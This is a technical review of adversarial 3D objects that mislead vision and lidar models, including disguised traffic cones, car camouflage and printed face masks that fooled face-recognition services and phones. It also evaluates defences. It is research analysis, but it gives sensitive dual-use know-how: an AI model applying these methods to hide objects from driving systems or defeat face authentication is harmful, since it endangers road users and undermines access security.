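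The same experiment shows why a test in a new renderer needs randomly altered objects as well as unaltered ones. At dusk, DETR's average precision was 100% on the car with ordinary paint but only 10% on a car covered in random noise. CAMOU and FCA both reduced it to zero, only 10 percentage points lower than random noise did. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Meloni and colleagues tested random alterations in the new renderer, so some of the success they measured there may not have come from the optimisation.

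## What happens when camera and lighting are unknown?

The tests in Mitsuba copied the camera and lighting exactly, but an attacker can rarely look these settings up. The attacker can instead estimate them from a picture of the unaltered object and optimise for the estimate, or make an object that works under many settings. Xiao and colleagues tried both with altered shapes. They demonstrated estimation on only two scenes and measured success over a range of viewpoints without changing the renderer.

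### Estimating the settings from one picture

Estimation starts with the target renderer's picture I′ of the unaltered object S, made with a camera P\* and lighting L\* that the attacker doesn't know. The method has four steps.

Step one finds the camera. The attacker has a mask M, which is 1 at every pixel that shows the object and 0 elsewhere. The differentiable renderer draws the object as a plain silhouette, and the program adjusts the camera's distance and three angles to minimise

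‖R_mask(S; P) − M‖².

If both silhouettes are purely black and white, this number is the count of pixels where they differ. Lighting doesn't affect a silhouette, so the attacker can find the camera before knowing anything about the lights.

The gradient for this step comes entirely from the outline, because the inside of a silhouette is uniform. The step therefore needs a renderer that handles moving edges, such as Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which Xiao and colleagues used.

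Some outlines fit more than one camera position. From far away, for example, an aeroplane has nearly the same outline from directly above as from directly below. The method also treats the camera's field of view as fixed, so the attacker has to know or guess it. Xiao and colleagues don't report how close their camera estimates came to the true values.

Step two keeps the estimated camera P̂ and looks for lighting that reproduces the colours in the original picture, by minimising

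‖M ∘ (R(S; P̂, L) − I′)‖².

The symbol ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the mask removes the background from the comparison. The lighting L consists of five distant lamps and an even background light. Each lamp has two angles and three colour values, and the background light has three colour values, so the program has 28 numbers to fit.

A wrong lighting estimate can match the picture and still mislead a shape attack. The grey triangle from the earlier example had a brightness of 0.636 under a side lamp and a background light of 0.3. A background light of 0.795 with no lamp would give the same brightness, but tilting the triangle would no longer change it. A second triangle facing the lamp directly would distinguish the two cases, since its brightness would be 0.8 with the lamp and 0.636 without it. An object with surfaces facing many directions therefore provides more information about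 the lighting than a flat panel does. The attacker also needs to know the object's colour, because either dark paint or weak light can make a pixel dark.

Even the best fit is only approximate, because the surrogate renderer leaves out the shadows and interreflection in Mitsuba's pictures.

Step three optimises the mesh under the estimated camera and lighting. The program adds small random errors to both estimates as it runs, which is EOT over a narrow range, so that the attack doesn't depend on the estimates being exact. Xiao and colleagues also kept optimising until the model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, whereas in the test with known settings they had used the smoothest mesh that produced the target label. The higher confidence may have helped as much as the random errors, but they didn't test the two separately.

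In step four, the attacker puts the altered object S′ back in the original scene and renders it with the target renderer's true settings. The attacker optimised S′ using g(R(S′; P̂, L̂)), but the attack has to succeed on g(R′(S′; P\*, L\*)).

### What the attacker still knows

The attacker has the object's mesh, the original picture, the object's mask in that picture and full access to the vision model. The attacker lacks only the camera and lighting settings and the target renderer's gradients. "Unknown" here means that the attacker isn't given the settings, which are fixed and can be estimated from a picture.

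These conditions could hold for a security camera pointed at a parked car, if the attacker can obtain a frame from it. But an estimate of the sunlight made in the morning would be wrong by the afternoon. The method suits a camera on a moving vehicle even less, because the view keeps changing.

Recent attacks often assume that the attacker knows the camera settings. For example, *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) inserts an artificial pedestrian into driving scenes using the camera's known position and lens settings.

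In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) also take the camera and the object's position as given, but they estimate the lighting much as Xiao and colleagues do. Their attack recolours a plate or bowl to disrupt robot control models. Before the attack, they adjust PyTorch3D's lights and materials until its render of the unaltered object matches the simulator's pictures, then keep those values fixed. Their version also fits the lamp's position and the material's shininess, which MeshAdv's matt surrogate can't represent.

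To check the fit, the object in the robot's camera images was replaced with PyTorch3D's rendering of it in its original colours. Average task success fell only from 90.0% to 87.8%. Success was 81.1% with random noise on the object and 48.4% with the optimised texture. But the final tests also used PyTorch3D's rendering of the object, so they don't show whether the texture would work in the simulator's own renderer.

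### Two successful scenes

Xiao and colleagues tested their full method on one classifier scene and one detector scene, both rendered in Mitsuba. For the classifier, they placed an aeroplane outdoors under light from the sky. The classifier labelled the aeroplane "airliner" before the attack and "hammerhead", the shark they had chosen as the target, after it.

To test the attack on the detector, they added the Stanford Bunny to an indoor scene with several chairs and altered the bunny's shape to hide the leftmost chair. The detector missed that chair in the Mitsuba image. Control images with the unaltered bunny help rule out the possibility that adding any bunny would have hidden the chair.

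Both attacks were targeted and succeeded, whereas targeted attacks mostly failed when Xiao and colleagues simply moved their earlier meshes to Mitsuba. They show that a precise attack is possible when the camera and lighting are unknown, but not how often it works, because there is no success rate over many scenes. An attack that works one time in ten could also produce two good examples if the researchers tried enough scenes. The hammerhead shark may also have been a fairly easy target, since its long body and wide crosspiece make it look a little like an aeroplane.

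Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat the attack with a deliberately wrong camera, without the random errors, or with random dents, so it is also unclear how much each step contributed.

### Covering a range of viewpoints

An attacker who can't get a picture of the scene can optimise the shape over a range of views instead. Xiao and colleagues did this with 5, 10 or 15 horizontal camera angles, then tested the shapes from 20 new angles within the same range. The table gives the targeted success rates.

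| Views used in the attack | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More views helped in every range, and success was still rising at 15 views. A wide range is difficult because the same dents have to work from all its angles, as well as because the gaps between views are larger. Success was 67% with five views across 15 degrees, an average of one every 3 degrees, but 48% with 15 views across 60 degrees, a similar spacing of one every 4 degrees.

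The widest range covers only a sixth of a full circle. The new views also came from the renderer used in the attack, so these figures would probably be lower with a different renderer.

### Shapes that had to work in a new renderer

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues changed only the shape of a traffic cone to hide it from a driving system's camera and lidar together. They moved each vertex by at most 2 centimetres along each axis. Several of them had also worked on MeshAdv, and they used the same differentiable renderer for camera images. During optimisation, they randomly shifted and turned the cone to imitate a car approaching from different positions.

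They then rendered the cone between 5 and 35 metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded road scenes. The attack succeeded in about 80% of cases without random positions in the optimisation and about 96% with them. Success required both sensors to miss the cone, so the camera's detector must have missed it at least that often.

Next, they put the cone into LGSVL, a driving simulator built on the Unity game engine, and had Baidu's Apollo software drive a car towards it at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. According to the software's logs, the camera and the lidar each missed the altered cone in every frame.

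Compared with two pictures, this is much stronger evidence that an altered shape can still work with a new renderer and a moving camera. But all the runs used the same cone on the same single-lane road, so they are closer to 100 repeats of one test than to different tests. The cone also grew larger in the car's view, but the viewing angle changed little. In the earlier test of positions, the cone was at most 10 centimetres to one side, which changes the viewing direction by about one degree at a distance of 5 metres. The high success rate is therefore compatible with the much lower rates that Xiao and colleagues found over a wide range of angles.

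Cao and colleagues also tested random dents, which few studies in this area do. At a fixed distance in the original renderer, random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in 8% of scenes, while the optimised shape hid it in 100%.

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, compared shape and texture attacks meant to hide cars from detectors that search aerial photographs. They optimised one deformation, or one texture, for a collection of car models, with random positions and rotations and a camera within 20 degrees of vertical. They optimised both kinds of attack in PyTorch3D and ran the final test in Cycles, Blender's physically based renderer.

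Their success rate is the number of cars that a detector missed only after the alteration, minus the number it found only after the alteration, divided by the number it found before.

| Alteration | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised shape | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Optimised texture, any colours | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Optimised texture, few colours, coarse blocks, some areas left bare | 12.7% | 44.6% |
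| Random texture, few colours, coarse blocks | 3.2% | 20.2% |

The altered shape lost 11 points in Blender and the unrestricted texture lost 26, the opposite of what one might expect from the analysis of shadows and shading. One likely reason is that the deformation was large. The attack could move the surface outwards by up to 40% of the car's width, which changes the outline as well as the shading, and an outline changes little between renderers. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call such large deformations impractical. Missing a badly swollen car is also a more understandable mistake for a detector than missing a car with faint dents.

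The detectors were less reliable in Blender even without an attack. They were trained on PyTorch3D images, where their average precision was above 99%, but it was between 79% and 98% on unaltered cars in Blender. This probably explains why random colours became more effective in Blender, and why the most restricted texture worked better there than in the renderer used to make it. Some of the shape attack's success may have the same cause. A test with random deformations of the same size would help to separate the attack's effect from the detectors' lower reliability.

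### Average success and worst-case success

An object optimised over a range of conditions can still fail badly in some of them. Suppose one texture hides a car completely in nine kinds of light but not at all in a tenth, while another lets the detector find the car 15% of the time in each of the ten. The average detection rates are 10% and 15%, so minimising the average would favour the first texture, even though it always fails in the tenth kind of light.

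In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes existing car camouflage fragile. Their method searches for the camera positions and lighting under which the current texture is least effective and concentrates the optimisation on them. It also renders the car with Gaussian splats that store the paint's colour separately from the light falling on it, so the program can change the lighting during the attack. In digital tests, they report average precision 6.56% lower than with the best competing method. That figure is an average, so it is only indirect evidence of better results in the worst conditions.

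### Car textures under new weather and cameras

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues tested published textures under conditions that the attackers hadn't chosen. *ALLUDE*, released in July 2026, runs attacks in Unreal Engine 5.7 with a choice of nine weather and lighting conditions and five camera paths. Two of the cameras stay still, two circle the car at different distances, and one flies over it.

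The researchers put three published camouflages, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, on the same Audi. They also tested ordinary paint, random noise and their own texture. They had optimised that texture for one fixed, raised camera at clear noon, with effectively no limit on its colours. The table gives the average precision of the detector DETR from that camera, so a lower number means the car is better hidden.

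| Texture | Clear noon | Dusk | Night | Rain: light / medium / heavy | Fog: light / medium / heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 10% | 0% | 53 / 10 / 3% | 100 / 100 / 0% |
| CAMOU | 100% | 0% | 0% | 43 / 2 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| FCA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98 / 12 / 0% | 6 / 0 / 0% |
| RAUCA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
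| *ALLUDE*'s own | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

RAUCA hid the car in all nine conditions, while CAMOU and FCA failed at clear noon. Success at dusk, at night or in heavy rain is weak evidence that a particular attack works, because random noise did almost as well in those conditions. Averaged over all nine conditions, the detector's precision was 49% with CAMOU and 42% with random noise.

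The results for clear noon and the two lighter fogs are more informative, because random noise had no effect in those conditions but RAUCA and *ALLUDE*'s own texture hid the car completely. *ALLUDE*'s result is good evidence that a texture optimised only for noon can work in fog, at least from the same camera position.

Moving the camera was harder on the successful textures. All the results below are for clear noon.

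| Texture | Fixed, raised | Fixed, in front | Flying over | Circling nearby | Circling far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 100% | 100% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 96% | 64% | 70% | 95% |
| CAMOU | 100% | 100% | 76% | 70% | 97% |
| FCA | 100% | 53% | 82% | 76% | 86% |
| RAUCA | 0% | 20% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| *ALLUDE*'s own | 0% | 33% | 78% | 76% | 95% |

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues conclude that every texture is much less effective when the camera moves. For CAMOU and FCA, this is true only when compared with their fixed-camera results in dark or wet conditions. At noon, they had no effect when viewed from the fixed, raised camera and a small effect when viewed from the moving ones. No texture reliably hid the car from a moving camera, and only RAUCA did clearly better than random noise. Across the three moving cameras, the detector's precision averaged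 54% with RAUCA, 76% with random noise and between 81% and 83% with the other three textures.

Under moving cameras, RAUCA's texture outperformed *ALLUDE*'s, even though *ALLUDE*'s had the advantage of being made for DETR and RAUCA's was made for another detector. RAUCA's texture had been optimised over many views of the car, and *ALLUDE*'s for only one. This suggests that varied views during optimisation can matter more than knowing the detector, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

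CAMOU was optimised against Mask R-CNN, and FCA and RAUCA against YOLOv3, so all three textures faced a new detector, a new version of the engine and new conditions at once. Another comparison, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), uses YOLOv3 to generate its textures and tests FCA, RAUCA and others in CARLA from 1,440 directions, spaced every 2 degrees around the car at eight elevations. Running YOLOv3 as well as DETR on the same Unreal Engine 5.7 images would help to separate renderer transfer from model transfer.

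### A sample of many kinds of attack

The researchers also used *ALLUDE* to make new attacks on ten kinds of object. The ten objects, nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four optimisation methods and three detectors give 5,400 possible configurations. The researchers ran 100 of these, chosen so that the options within each category appeared about equally often.

In 14 of these, the detector couldn't find even the unaltered object, which left 86 to score. The attack lowered average precision by at least 10 percentage points in 62 of them and brought it below 50% in 40, a success rate of 46.5%. Each attack could change a colour value by up to half the full range, which would make many of the textures plainly visible. The reported results don't include random textures for these objects, so it's unknown how much of the success comes from optimisation.

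The type of object mattered most. The rate was 100% for traffic lights, 80% for buses, 50% for cars, 30% for stop signs and 0% for fire hydrants. In a statistical model of the results, object type accounted for 22% of the fit and the camera path for 10%. Weather, optimisation method and detector had no significant effect. These estimates are rough because the model had 26 predictors and only 86 results.

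Each object also appeared in only one setting, such as a hydrant on a small-town pavement or a bus on a city street, so each object's effect includes that of its surroundings. The attack could recolour only the pedestrians' clothes and the face of the stop sign, which may have contributed to the low success rates for attacks on pedestrians and the stop sign.

Attacks succeeded in 78% of configurations with the fixed, raised camera but in 20% with the camera that flew over the object. Movement alone doesn't explain the differences, because attacks succeeded less often with the fixed camera in front of the object (41%) than with the cameras that circled it nearby (65%) or far away (45%).

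The program scored each texture under the same conditions it had used to optimise it, so the attacker always knew the weather in advance. The small effect of weather therefore doesn't mean that these textures would still work if the weather changed.

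## Do the attacks work on manufactured objects?

Altered objects can still mislead vision models after being printed and photographed, but the evidence is much better for altered colours than for altered shapes. Xiao and colleagues did not manufacture their MeshAdv meshes, so their success rates apply only to rendered images. Later studies each printed between one and about 50 objects.

### A camera as the target renderer

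A photograph is like an image from an unfamiliar renderer whose settings the attacker doesn't know. Manufacture adds a further difficulty, because the printed object is not quite the one the attacker designed. The model's output is now

g(R′(M(S′); P\*, L\*)),

where M turns the digital mesh S′ into a real object, and R′ stands for everything that real light and a real camera do to produce the picture.

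Colour is the most obvious problem, because printers can't make every colour a screen can show. Some attackers therefore add a "non-printability score" to their loss function. As Hull and colleagues describe it, the score is the product of the distances between a chosen colour and each colour the printer can make, so it is zero when the printer can match the colour exactly.

Athalye and colleagues found that commercial 3D printing reproduced even printable colours with large errors, which varied from print to print. So they included random colour errors in EOT, multiplying each red, green and blue value by 0.7 to 1.3 and then adding or subtracting up to 0.15. A red value of 0.5 could become anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. They also varied the overall brightness from half to double and added camera noise.

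A pattern can survive such large errors because neighbouring colours usually shift together. If two adjacent points have values of 0.8 and 0.775, they differ by about six grey levels. A printer that darkens both by 30% changes them to 0.56 and 0.543, which still differ by more than four levels.

Printing and photography also blur fine detail. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, the 2026 paper on car camouflage, reports that its attack's success rate in the CARLA simulator dropped by 13 to 14 percentage points without a penalty on differences between neighbouring colours. It attributes the drop to fine, noisy patterns disappearing as the camera's distance and angle change.

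Finishing an object could also remove small dents. In the earlier example of a fine mesh, raising a corner by 0.005 units darkened a small triangle by about five grey levels. If a model two units long is printed at 20 centimetres, the corner rises by half a millimetre, which sanding or a coat of varnish could remove. On an object 5 metres long, it would rise by more than a centimetre.

Highlights on a shiny surface can hide both colours and dents, which is one reason to print camouflage on matt film. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour balance, reduces noise and compresses the picture. These adjustments depend on the rest of the scene, so the same object can look different against a new background.

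### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues made the first 3D-printed adversarial objects, a turtle and a baseball. They changed only the colours, using EOT to make the attack work from many viewpoints. The randomly chosen target labels were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it, then classified them with Inception-v3, the same classifier they had used in the attack.

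| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph, so neither printing nor unusual angles can explain its errors on the adversarial prints. When it didn't give an adversarial print the target label, it often gave one related to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball.

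This is strong evidence that such objects can exist, but two objects are too few to show how often the method works. Success in simulation varied widely between textures, so the baseball's lower rate might reflect an unlucky combination of object and target. Athalye and colleagues don't report simulated success rates for these two textures, so we can't tell how much printing lowered them.

### Twenty objects on three backgrounds

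Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects made with TT3D, which changes colour and shape together. They had optimised ten against ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121. They placed each object on three backgrounds, circled it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds and tested 200 frames from each video.

Targeted success on the classifiers used in the attack ranged from 76% to 92%, depending on the background. The table compares averages over the three backgrounds with the earlier results in nvdiffrast, the renderer used for the optimisation.

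| Attack made on | Attacked classifier: rendered | Attacked classifier: printed | Ten other classifiers: rendered | Ten other classifiers: printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 89.0% | 83.1% | 65.4% | 51.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.7% | 82.4% | 51.1% | 38.1% |

The prints lost between 6 and 14 points, but still succeeded more often against the attacked classifiers than the digital objects had in MeshLab (60.7% and 74.7%). So attacks don't always transfer worse to a real camera than to another rendering program. The comparison is rough, because the rendered tests covered 100 objects while only 20 were printed, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose those 20.

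The individual results behind the averages for other classifiers range from 21.2% to 90.4%. Some of this variation comes from the background. The ten objects made for ResNet-101 fooled the related ResNet-50 in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another. TT3D optimised its objects against a plain white background, so they were not adapted to either of these.

Each background provided 2,000 frames per set of objects, but these came from only ten videos, and neighbouring frames look alike. The results are therefore better evidence of performance across different angles than across different objects. Huang and colleagues also printed no objects with only the shape or only the colours altered, so the results can't separate the effect of shape from that of colour.

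### Printed faces

Shape has a clearer purpose in attacks on face recognition, because many systems check for depth to reject a photograph held up to the camera. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a method they call AT3D to make 3D-printed, coloured pieces of a face that an attacker wears to pass as someone else.

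A face recognition model turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x). It accepts two pictures as the same person if

f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (|f(x₁)| |f(x₂)|)

exceeds a threshold. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the attacker tries to bring it close to 1.

AT3D doesn't move each vertex independently. It uses a statistical model of human faces, in which

shape = average shape + B₁α + B₂β,
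colour = average colour + B₃τ.

The matrices B₁, B₂ and B₃ describe how real faces vary in identity, expression and colour. The attack adjusts only the 224 numbers in α, β and τ, so every result is a mixture of plausible faces. As with TT3D, linking the vertices this way improved transfer to other models. It also reduced the self-intersections and stray vertices that make a mesh hard to print.

Yang and colleagues tested shape and colour separately only in simulation. The table shows how often their attacks fooled one commercial recognition service, averaged over the three models they used to create the attacks.

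| Part of the face covered | Only shape optimised | Only colour optimised | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 44.8% | 42.3% | 52.8% |
| Eyes and nose | 82.1% | 77.8% | 88.0% |
| Area under a respirator | 35.2% | 38.7% | 45.5% |

Shape and colour contributed about equally, unlike in the driving experiments with the grey cylinder, where colour accounted for nearly all of the effect. But the optimisation started from the victim's face, so the "shape" attacks could already have the victim's colours, and the "colour" attacks could already have the victim's shape. In another simulated test on a commercial service, the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time when it started from the victim's face and 41.5% when it started from the attacker's.

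The physical tests used printed meshes for 50 pairs of attackers and victims. The meshes raised the pairs' average similarity scores on three commercial services from 22% to 82%, from 9% to 84% and from 24% to 75%. Four services that check for fake faces each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 disguised attackers.

The researchers also tested two phones and two access-control systems, all with depth sensors. The access-control systems also had infrared cameras. One device matched the attacker to the victim in 33 of 50 cases, but its check for fake faces reduced successful attacks to 23. The other three devices, each tested on ten pairs, accepted six, seven and three attackers.

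These are impressive results on systems whose internals the attackers didn't know, but the experiments had no control with an unoptimised print of part of the victim's face. Such a print might fool the systems simply because it resembles the victim, as an ordinary mask would. The comparison with the attacker's bare face can't separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the disguise.

### Why lidar attacks use shape

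A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse comes back after a time t, the surface is at a distance of

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. Moving a surface back by 5 centimetres delays the return by a third of a nanosecond, while repainting it leaves the delay unchanged. Paint can affect the strength of the reflection, which some systems also use, but the positions of the points depend on shape.

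The sensor also limits what a shape attack can do. Every point has to lie where a laser pulse first hits a surface. An attacker who alters an object can move each point nearer or farther along the pulse's path, but can't place points freely as a digital attack on a point cloud can.

In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this approach against Baidu's Apollo driving software. Their program calculates where the laser pulses would hit an altered object and adds those points to a real scan of a road. It then adjusts the object's vertices so that Apollo fails to detect it, using the same kind of smoothness penalty as MeshAdv and another penalty on large vertex movements.

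Apollo sorts the points into cells and counts the points in each. A point that crosses a boundary changes the counts suddenly, which causes the same problem for gradients as a triangle's edge crossing the centre of a pixel. The researchers solved this by sharing each point among neighbouring cells. A point three tenths of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the first count and 0.3 to the second, so a small movement changes both smoothly. Because this differs from Apollo's real counting, they later made the transition sharper to help the attack transfer to Apollo itself.

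In simulation, the attack started from a cube in 45 combinations of position and orientation. It hid the object in 32 of them (71%) when the cube was 50 centimetres wide and in 23 (51%) when it was 75 centimetres wide. A search without gradients succeeded in 28 and 16, respectively.

They then 3D-printed one object, optimised to work from several positions and angles, and drove a car with a lidar past it. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames. In a separate drive past an ordinary box, Apollo detected the box in 12 of 18 frames. The printed object's result is direct evidence that an altered shape can work after manufacture, but it comes from only one object, and successive frames are so similar that the 36 misses are far from independent. Apollo also missed the box in six frames, so it could overlook an ordinary object of this kind.

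Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides a car from LiDAR detectors when placed on its roof. In simulation it succeeded about 80% of the time, while a random object on the roof had only a small effect. The same shape worked on many different cars. The attack transferred less reliably between detectors, succeeding about 66% of the time between PIXOR and a close variant, but only 20% and 8% between PIXOR and two detectors of different design.

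"Physically realizable" in the title means that the object has a limited size and produces points that a lidar could record. Tu and colleagues added those points to recorded road scans from the KITTI dataset and tested no manufactured object. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes the object as effectively hiding a vehicle when mounted on its roof, which a reader could easily mistake for a physical result.

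### Cameras and lidar together

Many driving systems combine a camera with lidar, so the lidar may still detect an object that fools only the camera. Changing an object's shape can affect both sensors at once, because moving a surface changes its shading and outline in the image as well as its distance from the laser. The altered traffic cone by Cao, Wang and colleagues used this effect, but its 100 collisions happened in a driving simulator.

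Hull and colleagues describe two other attacks on combined systems. Both turn altered point clouds into coloured meshes, so the attacker can use shape against the lidar and colour against the camera. One aims for an object that someone could print once and use in many scenes. Such an object would be more worthwhile to manufacture, but harder to design than one that only has to be hidden in a single known place.

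### Has better rendering closed the gap?

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026) states that recent differentiable renderers have "substantially bridged the digital-to-physical domain gap". Its example is OPDR, which the same research group introduced in earlier work on car camouflage. The paper concludes that transfer between vision models is now the main obstacle to physical attacks.

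OPDR models direct light, light reflected from the surroundings, and how a surface scatters light in different directions. It also softens edges so that gradients can pass through them. These features address weaknesses of older renderers, so there is good reason to expect better physical results.

The group's own physical test still shows a gap between simulation and the real world. They optimised a camouflage with OPDR, tested it in CARLA, then covered a 1:18 scale model car with the printed pattern and photographed it under various conditions. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

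| Detectors | CARLA | Scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Four used in the attack | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The paper attributes the loss of about 10 points to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where the group took the photographs. That is plausible, but such differences are part of the gap the renderer is supposed to have closed.

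A loss of 10 points is small compared with some earlier results. RAUCA's camouflage, for example, was far less effective on scale models than in CARLA. But TT3D lost a similar 6 to 14 points using nvdiffrast, a renderer from 2020. These comparisons involve different models and measures, so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to OPDR.

The paper also reports that several older attacks became more effective when moved to OPDR. It measured this in CARLA, so the result concerns transfer to another renderer. It doesn't compare printed camouflages made with OPDR to ones made with an older renderer under the same conditions.

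Liu, Yan and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2025. Their car camouflage method combines a differentiable renderer with a physically based one and also adjusts how the texture maps onto the car. They tested the full method in the physical world against versions with part of it removed. Average accuracy across six detectors was 21% with the full method and 51% without the combination of renderers, where lower accuracy means a better attack. The benefit of combining renderers ranged from 7 percentage points on SSD to 77 on YOLOv3.

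More realistic rendering can therefore greatly change how well a manufactured texture works, though how much depends on the detector. Neither of these car studies altered the car's shape, so their results don't show whether the dents in a mesh like MeshAdv's would survive printing and still work in camera images.

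## Which defences work against altered shapes and textures?

Xiao and colleagues expected altered shapes to be harder to detect than added patterns, but didn't test this. Later experiments show that patch detectors do poorly on textures covering a whole surface. There seems to be no published test of a patch detector on an object altered only in shape.

### What patch detectors assume

Most patch defences look for a small region that doesn't belong to the object and remove it. If the pattern covers the whole object, its border looks like the object's ordinary outline, and removing the pattern also removes the object. This already happens with some patches. Liu, Levine and colleagues describe cases in which Segment and Complete correctly blacked out a patch, but the detector then missed the object that the patch covered. Attackers also have a reason to cover the whole object, since Yeghiazaryan,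 Namburu and colleagues found that full camouflage hid vehicles better than camouflage with bare areas.

SentiNet pastes the region that most influences a classifier's output onto other pictures and checks whether they get the same label. This test can't reliably distinguish altered objects from ordinary ones, because pasting in a whole object usually gives the other pictures that object's label even if nobody has altered it.

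An altered shape adds no pattern. On a plain object, dents only make some areas slightly lighter or darker. If this shading spreads a window's pixels evenly over ten grey levels, the window's entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 on Jedi's scale from 0 to 8, which is far below the entropy of a typical patch.

A defender who has the mesh file could inspect its geometry, but a camera system receives only images. *SAGA* (2022) trained a network to tell altered meshes from originals, though its attack targets networks that read meshes directly rather than rendered images.

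### Patch detectors on whole-surface textures

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first tests an enlarged patch against FNC, a defence that limits how strongly any part of a picture can activate a detector's internal features. With a patch of normal size, FNC kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37% without a defence. When the patch was one and a half times as wide and optimised against FNC, the defence made no significant difference.

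They then put a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person and optimised the colours through a renderer. The detector Faster R-CNN had a precision of 88.5% on random colours and almost zero on the optimised ones. Seven defences, including Jedi, NAPGuard and Segment and Complete, raised precision on the optimised colours to 5.3% at most, although the attacker hadn't prepared for any of them. Segment and Complete also lowered precision on the random colours to 48.5%, probably because it mistook harmless clothing for a patch and blacked out the wearer.

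For the physical test, the researchers printed four outfits and filmed two people turning around in them. Two defences, NAPGuard and Segment and Complete, did not change the attack success rate at all for any of the outfits, probably because they found nothing to remove. The most effective outfit hid its wearer in 96% of frames without a defence, and in 65% to 98% of frames depending on which of nine defences was used. The attacker had optimised it against only two of the nine.

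Chen and colleagues tested Tex3D, their texture attack on robot control models, against four simple filters: JPEG compression, added noise, median blur and a reduction in colour levels. Under attack, the OpenVLA model failed 88.1% of the time without a defence and between 86.6% and 87.3% of the time with a filter. The attacker hadn't optimised the texture against these particular filters, but had included random blur and changes in brightness and contrast during optimisation. The texture also had only one colour per vertex, which left little fine detail for a filter to destroy. None of the filters is designed to detect a patch, so the result doesn't show whether detection would work.

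### A defence designed for textures too

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared patches and textures more directly in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They took a Faster R-CNN already trained to resist faint pixel noise and added one defence at a time. The attacker knew each defence and optimised against it. The table gives average precision for detecting people.

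| Added defence | Patch | Clothing, any colours | Clothing, camouflage colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Segment and Complete | 55.5% | 26.1% | 41.0% |
| Jedi | 72.0% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| NAPGuard | 82.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| ASD | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Jedi raised precision by 17 points against the patch and NAPGuard raised it by 27, but both raised it by less than two points, if at all, against either kind of clothing. This is good evidence that whole-surface textures are harder to defend against than patches, although the patch tests used photographs and the clothing tests used rendered people.

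ASD, the paper's own method, compares neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring blocks two and four pixels wide. It marks areas where the contrast exceeds about 17% of the brightness range and blurs them instead of blacking them out. Blurring hides the pattern but usually keeps the wearer's outline. At the coarser scales it could erase a small or distant person, so ASD runs the detector on four versions of the picture, from unblurred to blurred at all three scales, and merges the results.

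An attacker can avoid the blur by keeping the pattern's contrast low. Such a patch lowered precision to 58.8% when ASD protected an ordinary detector. With the noise-resistant detector, precision was 92.7%, because a pattern too faint for ASD to mark is also closer to the noise that the detector was trained to resist.

A shape attack would probably exploit the same gap. The raised corner in the earlier triangle example darkened the surface by five grey levels, well below ASD's threshold of about 43. The blur would therefore not remove this darkening, and the detector would have to handle it. The detector was trained on changes of up to eight grey levels per pixel, which might help with faint shading but not with a moved outline. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested only patches, textures and pixel noise.

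### Training on rendered examples

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer even under the worst alteration that an attack can find. In symbols, it looks for

min over θ of E[ max over a of L(f_θ(x_a), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, x_a is an input with alteration a, and y is the correct answer. The training program attacks the model as it learns and trains it on the results.

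In 2018, Liu, Tao and colleagues tried an early version with rendered images, using adversarial lighting instead of altered shapes or textures. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, then tested it on 500 real photographs of oranges lit by a projector.

| Training images | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 images under random lighting | 40.4% |
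| With 100 images under adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

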